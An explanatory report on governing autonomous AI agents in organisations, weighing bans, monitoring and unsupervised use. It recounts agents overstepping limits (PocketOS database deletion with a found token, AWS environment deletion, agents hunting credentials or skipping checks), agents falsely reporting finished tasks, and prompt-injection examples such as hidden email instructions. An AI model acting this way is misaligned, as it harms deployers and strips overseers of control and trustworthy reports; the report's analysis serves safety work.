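# Monitoring, restricting or freeing autonomous AI agents inside organisations

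## What are AI agents in organisations, and what are the three ways to govern them?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools to reach a goal. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent asked to file someone's travel expenses will read the receipts, open the expense software, fill in the forms and submit them. Companies and public bodies use agents to write and test software, process invoices, deal with customers and search internal records.

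An organisation that uses an agent in its own operations (the *deployer*) must decide how much freedom to give it. It can forbid agents (*prohibition*), let them act within set limits while people or software check what they do (*monitored operation*), or let them run without such checks (*unsupervised operation*).

### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts (Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells agents built on them). The *model* reads text and produces text, including plans and requests for action. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine where its commands run. *Tools* are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or a command line. The *environment* is where the agent runs, and it determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach.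 An agent in a company also needs *credentials*, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that make other systems accept its requests.

An agent works in a loop. The model starts from the goal and writes a plan. It then requests one action, known as a *tool call*, such as running a command, sending an email or changing a record. The harness passes the request to the tool, which carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. The model revises the plan and requests the next action. This continues until the task is done or the agent stops to ask a person something.

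In Anthropic's example, the agent transcribes photos of receipts, picks out the amounts and vendors, chooses a category for each and submits them. The expense system then flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it takes steps that nobody scripted in advance. It asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, and continues with whatever it finds there.

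The harness might also contain an instruction never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. This instruction is only more text for the model, which will usually but not always follow it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, calls instructions alone "a weak defense." A rule inside the expense system that rejects unconfirmed claims works regardless of what the model does.

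### An employee, a program and an agent process an invoice

Organisations have long experience of controlling staff and software. OpenAI uses an invoice workflow to explain why neither kind of control quite fits an agent.

An employee processing an invoice compares it with the purchase order and the vendor record, and takes anything odd to someone more senior. Ordinary software applies fixed matching and payment rules very quickly, and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An AI agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose which tools to use, and adapt when information is missing.

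Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. The employee would recognise that renewing is a new commitment and ask first. The program has no rule for renewals and would stop. The agent may pay, because renewal keeps the invoices moving. The company may well permit payments of that size to that vendor, so the payment would pass every check, even though it would create a new contract, with legal consequences, that nobody authorised.

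This is an *overeager action*, a step that an agent takes to help with its task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. It can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. The company had approved the vendor, the amount and the payment system, but renewals were never part of the agent's task. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task at hand and requiring independent approval before any new commitment. Routine invoices would still go through automatically.

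Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, trace the poor fit to how agents come into being and choose what to do. An agent may exist for the length of one task, so a registration step that a person must perform either becomes a bottleneck or gets skipped. A model selects the actions while the agent runs, so nobody can list them beforehand by reading the code. And anyone able to call an AI service from a program can create an agent, which means that an organisation has to go looking for the agents it has. (The authors work for Aurite AI, which builds controls of this kind, and they report no measured outcomes. Theirs is an argument about design.)

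They also observe that conventional gateways check the wrong thing. A network rule that lets an agent reach the payment system does not limit which payments it makes, so they want checks on details such as the recipient and the amount. Those checks would have missed the subscription renewal, because its recipient and amount were both acceptable. Only a comparison with the assigned task would have caught it.

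### Prohibition, monitored operation and unsupervised operation

The policies differ in what the agent may do without a fresh decision, meaning a decision about that particular action by a person or a program other than the agent. They also differ in who can see what the agent is doing and stop it.

| Policy | What the agent may do without a fresh decision | Who can see it and stop it |
|---|---|---|
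| Prohibition | Nothing that the ban covers | Whoever enforces the ban, if they detect a breach |
| Monitored operation | Actions inside set limits | People, or software working for them, with records and a means of halting the agent |
| Unsupervised operation | Anything its tools and credentials allow | Nobody, until the effects show |

Each row covers a range of policies. A ban can apply to all agents or to one product. Some companies, for example, barred OpenClaw, an agent that runs directly on a user's machine. A ban can also apply to one class of action or data, so that agents may draft contracts but not sign them, or open any file except payroll. An agent under a ban that narrow keeps running, so the deployer still needs a policy for everything else it does.

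Monitored operation varies most in when the checks happen. Before an action runs, an *approval prompt* can ask a person to allow that one action, or an *automated action check*, which is software and often another AI model, can allow or block it. Afterwards, someone can review an *audit log*, a record that ties each action to the agent, the task and the person who authorised it. In Anthropic's applications, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". An agent might then read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Anthropic's coding agent can also present a whole plan for approval before it starts, so one human decision may cover dozens of tool calls.

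Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a decision that arrives after an action has taken effect is "not a control but a report". That seems right for a payment to a fraudster or a leaked customer file, but it is too strict for actions that someone can undo, since a prompt report is often enough to put those right.

A deployer that wants to be able to stop its agents needs a way both to end their tasks and to revoke their credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave another service with a valid access token, and that revoking a credential does not halt work already under way.

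Organisations may leave agents unsupervised by choice or through neglect. A company might reasonably decide that an agent tidying meeting notes in a scratch folder doesn't need supervision. In other cases, a trial ends and nobody removes the agent's access, or the audit log fills up and nobody opens it. An employee may also connect an agent to a work mailbox without telling anyone. This is an example of *shadow AI*, the use of AI tools at work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, the research firm Apprize360 asked 492 knowledge workers in March 2026 whether they had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval, and 52% said yes. The question covered chatbots as well as agents, and Okta sells software for finding and controlling both, so the figure is weak evidence of how many agents run unseen. It does suggest that most employers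 probably lack a complete list of the AI tools in use.

An agent that nobody watches in real time may still be supervised, since software may check its actions and somebody may read the log the next morning. Surveys often don't separate such agents from unsupervised ones. An organisation can also apply different policies to the same agent's actions, such as letting it read freely, requiring it to ask before sending anything, and barring it from signing anything.

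### Terms for limiting harm

One way to reduce the harm an agent does is to monitor it. Another is to limit how much harm it can do in the first place. Four security terms come up often in discussions of this second approach.

*Blast radius* is the harm an agent can still do after all enforced limits apply. If the payment system refuses any refund above $50, a customer-service agent can lose at most $50 on each mistaken refund. A thousand mistaken refunds could still add up to $50,000, so the number of refunds needs a limit too. OpenAI distinguishes blast radius from the *reachable surface*, which is everything the agent can read, change or contact. In its example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. This limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they might still get out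 by another permitted route. What the agent can read therefore needs limits as well.

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. For example, an agent that reconciles the March invoices can read only those invoices, and its access expires when it finishes.

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. For instance, a coding agent can work on a copy of the code on a machine with no connection to the live website. A harness does not provide this isolation by itself, so a deployer who assumes it does may have no sandbox.

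*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect the agent. For example, an email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to an outside address. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such instructions and monitors traffic for attacks, but says that even together its safeguards don't guarantee protection.

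In a second example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and instructions in the code repository tell the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. If the agent complies but has permission only to propose changes, not to merge them, and the repository's rules block the package, the damage is wasted time and a bad proposal for someone to reject. Those limits hold whether or not anyone is watching. An unsupervised agent in a tight sandbox may therefore be able to do less damage than a closely monitored one that can move money.

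### How widely organisations use agents

*The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey, reports survey results on the use of AI agents, defined as systems that can plan and execute multiple steps of a workflow autonomously. At organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,719 participants between 4 May and 8 June 2026. More than a third were C-level executives.

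Official figures are much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to May 2026, and 37% of those with at least 250 employees did. The share using agents must be smaller. Firm size explains part of the gap, since a firm with $1 billion in revenue usually has far more than 250 staff. The choice of respondents explains another part. ONS, the UK's statistics office, notes that surveys of senior executives tend to produce higher figures because they capture whether a firm uses any AI anywhere. Its own survey for June 2026 put AI use at 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees, while 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education. Staff using tools on their own initiative may account for some of that difference.

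The wording of survey questions matters as much. Okta reports that 92% of 292 executives described agent use in their organisation as widespread or moderate, but the question gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, and many people use those as assistants that suggest text or code. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, counted agents separately and found them at 7% of firms that used AI, or about 1% of all firms. It surveyed firms by phone between February and May 2025, which is too long ago to describe the present. Agents are probably now common in very large companies and still unusual in small ones.

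EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by EY, an accounting and consulting firm that advises clients on AI controls, and the research firm Oxford Economics. Agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of these leaders' organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Of the respondents, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% said they had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. These answers are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the halt would work.

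### What is at stake

The lapsing subscription is a small case, but it raises most of the issues a deployer has to weigh. Safety depends on what an agent might irreversibly commit, delete or disclose. Productivity suffers if a ban on agents leaves staff to handle every invoice, and may suffer if somebody must approve each one. Accountability depends on whether the company can later establish who authorised the renewal. OpenAI holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome.

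## What happens when agents run without oversight?

Many people already run agents with the checks switched off. The clearest figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users by default before running a command or modifying a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

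A developer who skips prompts may still be reading the screen or have put the agent in a sandbox, and the 62% includes people who waived a prompt once. The 25% covers interactive sessions, which have a person at the keyboard, so it presumably leaves out agents that a script starts at night. Anthropic released the figures while announcing that an automated action check would become the default on most of its plans from 14 August 2026, so it had a reason to show that people were abandoning prompts. The share of sessions with no check has probably fallen since. The figures are little guide to agents that process invoices or answer customers.

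### The case for leaving agents alone

An approval prompt stops the work until someone answers it, so an agent that asks a question at eleven at night may sit idle until morning. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, has agents work on research problems overnight, and its engineers find finished code changes waiting for review the next day. Those agents run with Anthropic's automated check, so they are not unsupervised. But the benefit comes from not waiting for a person, so an agent with no checks would have it too.

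Checking an agent's work can also cost more than it saves. Suppose a check takes a minute of somebody's time, worth about $1, and a mistake costs $20 to fix. Even a check that catches every mistake is then worth doing only if more than one run in twenty goes wrong. For an agent that sorts meeting notes, checking may well not be worth it.

Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its own product. Its automated check skips file reads and text searches, because these change nothing. It also skips the agent's edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can see and undo these using version control (software that keeps earlier versions of each file).

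The same argument applies to riskier work done in a sandbox, because an agent that cannot reach anything valuable can do little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new capability, and the isolation breaks as soon as a task needs the network or the host machine. Sandboxes therefore suit writing code or analysing a fixed set of data better than office work, where an agent is useful largely because it can reach the mailbox and the customer records.

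There is a good case for running agents without oversight when their tasks are easy to redo and they can't leave their environment. That case depends on the deployer being right about what the agents can access.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four possible reasons, and illustrates some of them with cases adapted from a log it keeps of its own agents' misbehaviour.

The first is overeagerness. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of some code. The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. A third tried to release some software, failed a preliminary check, and tried again with an option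 that skips the check. Anthropic says such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

An agent running without oversight can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cites a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

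An agent can also misjudge what its actions will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared database for a test copy. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs running on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. Clearer instructions might restrain an overeager agent, but they don't help much when the agent has its facts wrong.

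Prompt injection is the third reason, and the choice of model seems to matter a lot. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against agents with their permission checks off. Anthropic reports that the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its own latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is not a neutral source on how its models compare with a competitor's, and the tests used versions from July 2026 without the safeguards that both companies build into their browser extensions. Still, a deployer who removes every other check relies on the model's own resistance, which can differ greatly between products.

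The last possible cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it. The incidents below can all be explained without misalignment.

Some of the most alarming cases are near misses, including three actions that Anthropic says its automated check blocked inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another, long-running agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs occupying hundreds of AI chips. A third, given a request for read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control. Without the check, all three actions would probably have gone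 ahead.

### PocketOS loses its database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try things out away from real customers. When it hit a credential mismatch, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also be used to delete data at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production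 database in nine seconds.

The backups on the same volume also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote this about thirty hours after the deletion. Railway later recovered the data, as its employee Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. PocketOS was therefore without its recent data for about three days and lost a great deal of labour.

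Crane complains that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested by a program, as this one was, took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the same delay to those requests.

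PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, and Cursor's standing instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not asked for. Crane later asked the agent why it had ignored them, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, the agent was overeager and also made an honest mistake about what it was deleting. But a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is itself generated text, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

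### An outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an interruption that lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but this one went through without it.

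Amazon disputes the emphasis and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same interruption. It also says the event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

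These accounts fit together better than the argument over blame suggests. Amazon is right that the permissions were too broad whichever tool used them. Yet excessive permissions do no damage until someone or something uses them badly, and here an agent chose the destructive option. Amazon's own remedy included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so it evidently thought that a second pair of eyes would help. (AWS employees told the Financial Times about another outage, involving a different Amazon agent. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".)

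### Bad advice at Meta

In early 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information reported from internal documents that the agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The agent changed no systems itself, but its answer was wrong and somebody followed it. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), employees had access for almost two hours to company and user data they were not authorised to see.

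Meta rated the incident at the second-highest level on its severity scale, though a spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". In a statement that Futurism reproduces, the spokesperson also pointed out that a label marked the answer as automated and that the engineer who acted on it could have made other checks. That seems fair, because although the agent should not have posted without permission, the exposure also needed a person who was able to change access to sensitive data on the basis of a forum post.

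### A hijacked tool at Binance

Attackers got hold of an internal AI tool at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. The intrusion began in June 2026, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of sham interviews, they persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware.

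On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer, together with the AI tool, to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.3 billion.

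The Binance hack exploited a weakness in access. One of the company's own AI tools helped an intruder get from one engineer's machine to the systems of two colleagues with far more sensitive jobs. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the tool the only new element in an otherwise familiar attack. The final theft did not depend on the tool, and it is unclear whether the tool was an agent in the full sense.

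### Two weeks in a laboratory

Incident reports depend on what companies admit and what employees leak. Researchers can observe agents more closely in a setting they build themselves. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

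One study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. This is a particular problem without oversight, because a deployer who relies on the agent's own report would not learn that anything was wrong. The study was exploratory and its participants were often trying to provoke failures, so it can't indicate how often such failures would occur in an ordinary office.

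### How much risk do the incidents imply?

Some incidents blamed on AI agents did not involve AI. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a complete edited season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige*. Foreign outlets picked up the story, including TechRadar in *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Two days later Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4's investigation found that no AI was involved, as Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The edited season was still lost, and editors had to recut the show from the raw footage, which delayed the premiere until 2027.

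News coverage makes agents look worse than people who make the same mistakes. If Aftonbladet had reported from the start that a person deleted the files, few people outside Sweden would have heard about the deletion. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent errors with AI tools, but Amazon sells such tools and published no numbers. The coverage is also biased in the other direction. The AWS and Meta incidents became public because insiders talked to reporters, and other companies may have had similar incidents that nobody leaked.

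The larger difficulty is that nobody reports how many tasks agents complete without harm, so the rate of harm can't be calculated. A partial substitute comes from Gusto, a payroll software company and Anthropic customer, where the automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. But this is not a rate of harm, because some of the blocked actions were presumably harmless and the check will have missed some dangerous ones.

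Surveys of firms don't measure how often agents fail. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports on research from Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. "Rogue" has no settled meaning, and a respondent might use it for a leaked customer file or a badly worded email. Even with a strict definition, the percentage of firms affected would not show the risk per task, because a firm with one failure in a million tasks counts the same as a firm with one in ten.

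A deployer's own record of running an agent without serious failures proves less than people tend to think. Suppose an agent completes *n* similar and independent tasks with no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably plausible given the record. After 300 tasks without a serious failure, the true rate could therefore still be about one in a hundred.

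The chance of a disaster grows with the number of tasks agents run. If one task in 10,000 ends in disaster, a developer who runs a few hundred tasks will probably never see one, but a company that runs 10,000 a year has a 63% chance of at least one. The developer can therefore be confident in an agent that goes on to cause a disaster at the company. Real tasks also vary in risk more than this calculation assumes, and the dangerous ones may be those where something unexpected blocks the agent, as the credential mismatch did at PocketOS.

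Incidents are much better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. A single deletion proves that an access token allowed it, even if agents rarely go looking for tokens.

### What would have prevented the losses?

The table lists what might have stopped each incident or limited the damage. The entries are inferences from the published accounts.

| Incident | A check before the action | Narrower access | Recovery afterwards |
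|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would have worked if the checker saw that the volume held live data | A token limited to web domains could not have deleted anything | Railway recovered the data, but only after three days |
| AWS | A second engineer might have refused the deletion | A properly configured role would probably have blocked it | Engineers had to restore the service |
| Meta | The engineer could have withheld the post, if they had spotted the error | Tighter control over who can open up sensitive data | Closing the access ended the exposure but could not undo it |
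| Binance | A check on the tool's use might have exposed the intruders | Keeping the tool away from wallet developers' systems would have removed one route | Less than half the money frozen or intercepted within a week |

Live monitoring would have done little for PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read an alert and react. A check before the deletion could have helped, but only if the person or program responsible noticed the danger, which people often fail to do. At Binance, nine days passed between the attackers' use of the AI tool and the theft, so an audit log could have helped if someone had read it and recognised what it meant.

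The Meta case is harder for any monitor to catch. Posting an answer on an internal forum is about as harmless as an agent's actions get, so an automated check for deletions or leaks would have been unlikely to block it. A control would have been more promising at the later step, when a person changed who could see the data.

Narrower access is the strongest remedy in the PocketOS and AWS cases, because it works however fast the agent acts and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But the deployer has to know what the agent can access. PocketOS believed its agent was working in a staging environment, but the agent could use any credential it found on the machine. Leaving an agent alone in a staging environment seems sensible because mistakes there do little damage and can be reversed. Removing old tokens from that machine would have protected the database better than another written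 rule.

Backups help whatever caused the loss, even if nobody anticipated it, and a working backup would have saved the Swedish editors from having to do a recut. Backups have to be stored where the agent's credentials give it no access. They can't undo a leak or a completed payment, so an agent that can disclose data or move money needs limits that apply before it acts. Access limits alone won't prevent every problem, as the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example showed.

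## Do bans on AI agents work?

A company that doesn't know what an agent can access may ban it altogether. In early 2026, several technology firms did this with one agent, OpenClaw.

### The OpenClaw bans

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, relies on a separate model such as Claude or DeepSeek, and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. Seo (2026) explains in *AI Freely Controls Computers* that it can read email, manage a calendar, organise files and run commands. It also starts work by itself. According to the United Nations University, the agent reads a checklist every 30 minutes by default and decides whether anything on it needs action. A message from a colleague can also start it.

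Users can add *skills* to OpenClaw, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote on 30 January that people were already sharing thousands of skills and that a malicious one could steal a user's cryptocurrency. Because of the risk of prompt injection, he called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986.

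The software also had ordinary security flaws. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one that let a malicious web page take over the agent, turn off its safety controls and run commands on the computer. OpenClaw's developers released a fix in late January, before the flaw became public on 3 February, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. AISLE, a security firm, later counted 73 disclosed vulnerabilities, 15 of which its own AI system had found, though the count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that some users added to the risk by leaving the agent's control panel open to the internet.

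In early February, the Korean search company Naver, messaging company Kakao and second-hand marketplace Danggeun (also known as Karrot) told staff not to use OpenClaw at work. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices, and a representative said it was meant to protect the company's information assets.

Wired reported similar steps elsewhere that month. The head of Massive, a small company that sells access to web data, told employees to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. Valere, a software developer, banned it after an employee mentioned it on an internal channel. Valere's chief executive feared that OpenClaw on one developer's machine could reach the company's cloud services and its clients' data. A Meta executive told his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces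 Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, which seems to overstate an order one executive gave his own team. In March the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

These were mostly precautions. Kakao and Valere spoke of what the agent might expose, and neither described a loss it had already suffered.

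Several of the firms soon began working with OpenClaw or something like it. Valere let its research team run the agent on an old computer and gave a team 60 days to find out whether it could be made safe for business. Massive tested it on isolated machines in the cloud and then released ClawPod, which Massive says gives OpenClaw agents a web browser. Dubrink, a software company in Prague, bought a machine with no connection to its systems or accounts for employees to experiment on.

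Digital Today reports that Kakao connected PlayMCP, its platform for agent tools, to OpenClaw so that OpenClaw users could give their agents access to Kakao's calendar, maps and gift service. By June, Edaily was listing Naver among the Korean companies expanding their use of Claude. Meta launched a rival personal agent called Muse and then a version for small businesses, as Hale (2026) reported at the end of September in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*.

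The firms had banned one immature tool on company equipment, and they could still want agents in general. Kakao can keep OpenClaw off its own network without contradiction while its customers use it at home, and Naver adopted a different product from a supplier it can hold to a contract. Neither case shows that the bans failed. A firm can learn about such a tool at little risk by running it on an isolated machine, but this won't reveal how the tool would behave with a real mailbox and real customer records. Dubrink's technology chief said the company wasn't solving business problems with OpenClaw.

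### What happened to earlier bans

Companies went through something similar with chatbots. In spring 2023 Samsung barred ChatGPT and similar tools from company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. JPMorgan and Apple also restricted ChatGPT that year. By 2024 JPMorgan was giving tens of thousands of employees its own AI assistant. In 2026 Edaily listed Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, among the firms expanding their use of Claude.

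Another round of bans followed in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Korean telecoms and IT companies blocked the model on their networks, and that Naver and Kakao ruled out all external AI services at work. Naver moved to Claude about sixteen months later.

Bans on chatbots gave firms time to get a version they could accept. The main worry was that confidential data would leave the company, which a contract with the supplier can largely address. Agents can also delete data, make payments and publish material, and a contract cannot stop an agent from deleting the wrong database. The history of chatbot bans may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly employers should relax restrictions on agents.

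### The argument for prohibition

The case for a ban rests on four premises: agents can do irreversible harm, the tools are immature, the organisation can't yet see what agents do, and it loses little by waiting.

The first premise is true of some agents. PocketOS recovered its database only because its hosting company kept copies elsewhere. Meta's director of AI safety had an OpenClaw agent that suddenly began deleting her inbox in bulk. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Krebs on Security, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. But an agent that can only draft text or propose code changes can do little that is irreversible, so this premise supports a ban on particular actions, such as deleting records or sending money, more than a ban on agents.

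There was good evidence in early 2026 that OpenClaw was immature. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri, the technology chief of a security company, told Fortune (2026). The Register's *Clouds rush to deliver OpenClaw-as-a-service offerings* reported the research firm Gartner's judgement that OpenClaw "comes with unacceptable cybersecurity risk", and noted that several cloud companies were already offering it. Version 2.0, released in August, still had the sandbox off by default and stored passwords unencrypted. But other agents are older or have stricter defaults, so a company could accept this evidence and still ban only OpenClaw.

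A company with no list of its agents and no audit log has good reason to be cautious, because it would not notice a problem until the effects showed. But it would not notice an employee breaking a ban either. An employer needs much the same means of detection to enforce a ban as to supervise permitted use, at least on its own systems.

How much a company loses by waiting depends partly on the output it gives up, which varies greatly between tasks, and partly on what it does in the meantime. Valere's ban came with a test and a deadline, so it was likely to produce a better decision later. A ban with no plan for review may leave a company knowing no more in a year than it does now, while its competitors and its own staff gain experience. Alongside the bans, the Korean news outlet Asiae reported this view from people who wanted to "build and test" as much as they could. Official advice to use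 agents only for low-risk tasks for now is a middle position, since it amounts to a ban on using them for anything riskier.

### The principled version

Those four premises could all stop being true as agents and controls improve. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, makes an argument that depends less on today's products. It sorts systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between steps, then picks tools, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code on its own. The paper considers values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concludes that the risk to people rises with each transfer of control.

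One example is from 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than two thousand Soviet missiles were on the way. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was false. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone could check.

The argument is strongest where an error would be catastrophic and someone independent can catch it. It is weaker for an agent that sorts meeting notes, where handing over control adds very little risk. The risks of autonomy also have to be weighed against its benefits, which may rise with autonomy too. The paper acknowledges benefits such as efficiency and help for people with disabilities. Greater risk means such systems should not exist only if the benefits of the final step in autonomy never justify its risks, or if nobody can reliably confine the systems to the tasks where they do.

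The paper is often more useful to an employer as an argument against unsupervised operation than as an argument for a ban. It objects to the highest level of autonomy but accepts systems that leave people in control. It would probably accept a coding agent that runs its own code in a sandbox if a person reviews the result before release, but it would not accept the same agent with its approval prompts turned off and access to a production credential.

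### Do employees obey?

Surveys suggest that many workers would break a rule against AI tools. In the Okta survey described earlier, about half of the workers had used an AI tool without explicit approval. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, June 2026) put the figure at two-thirds. Akamai, which sells security software, reported that nearly half of workplace AI use bypasses corporate security. That figure is not comparable with the other two, because a few heavy users could account for much of the use.

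None of these figures measures defiance of a ban on agents. Most of the use probably involves chatbots, and Akamai's figure combines assistants, browser extensions and agents. People whose employers have never mentioned AI also count as using it "without explicit approval". The surveys don't compare similar firms with and without bans, so they can't show whether a ban reduces use, hides it, or both. Some of the sponsors sell tools for finding unapproved AI, so they gain from high figures.

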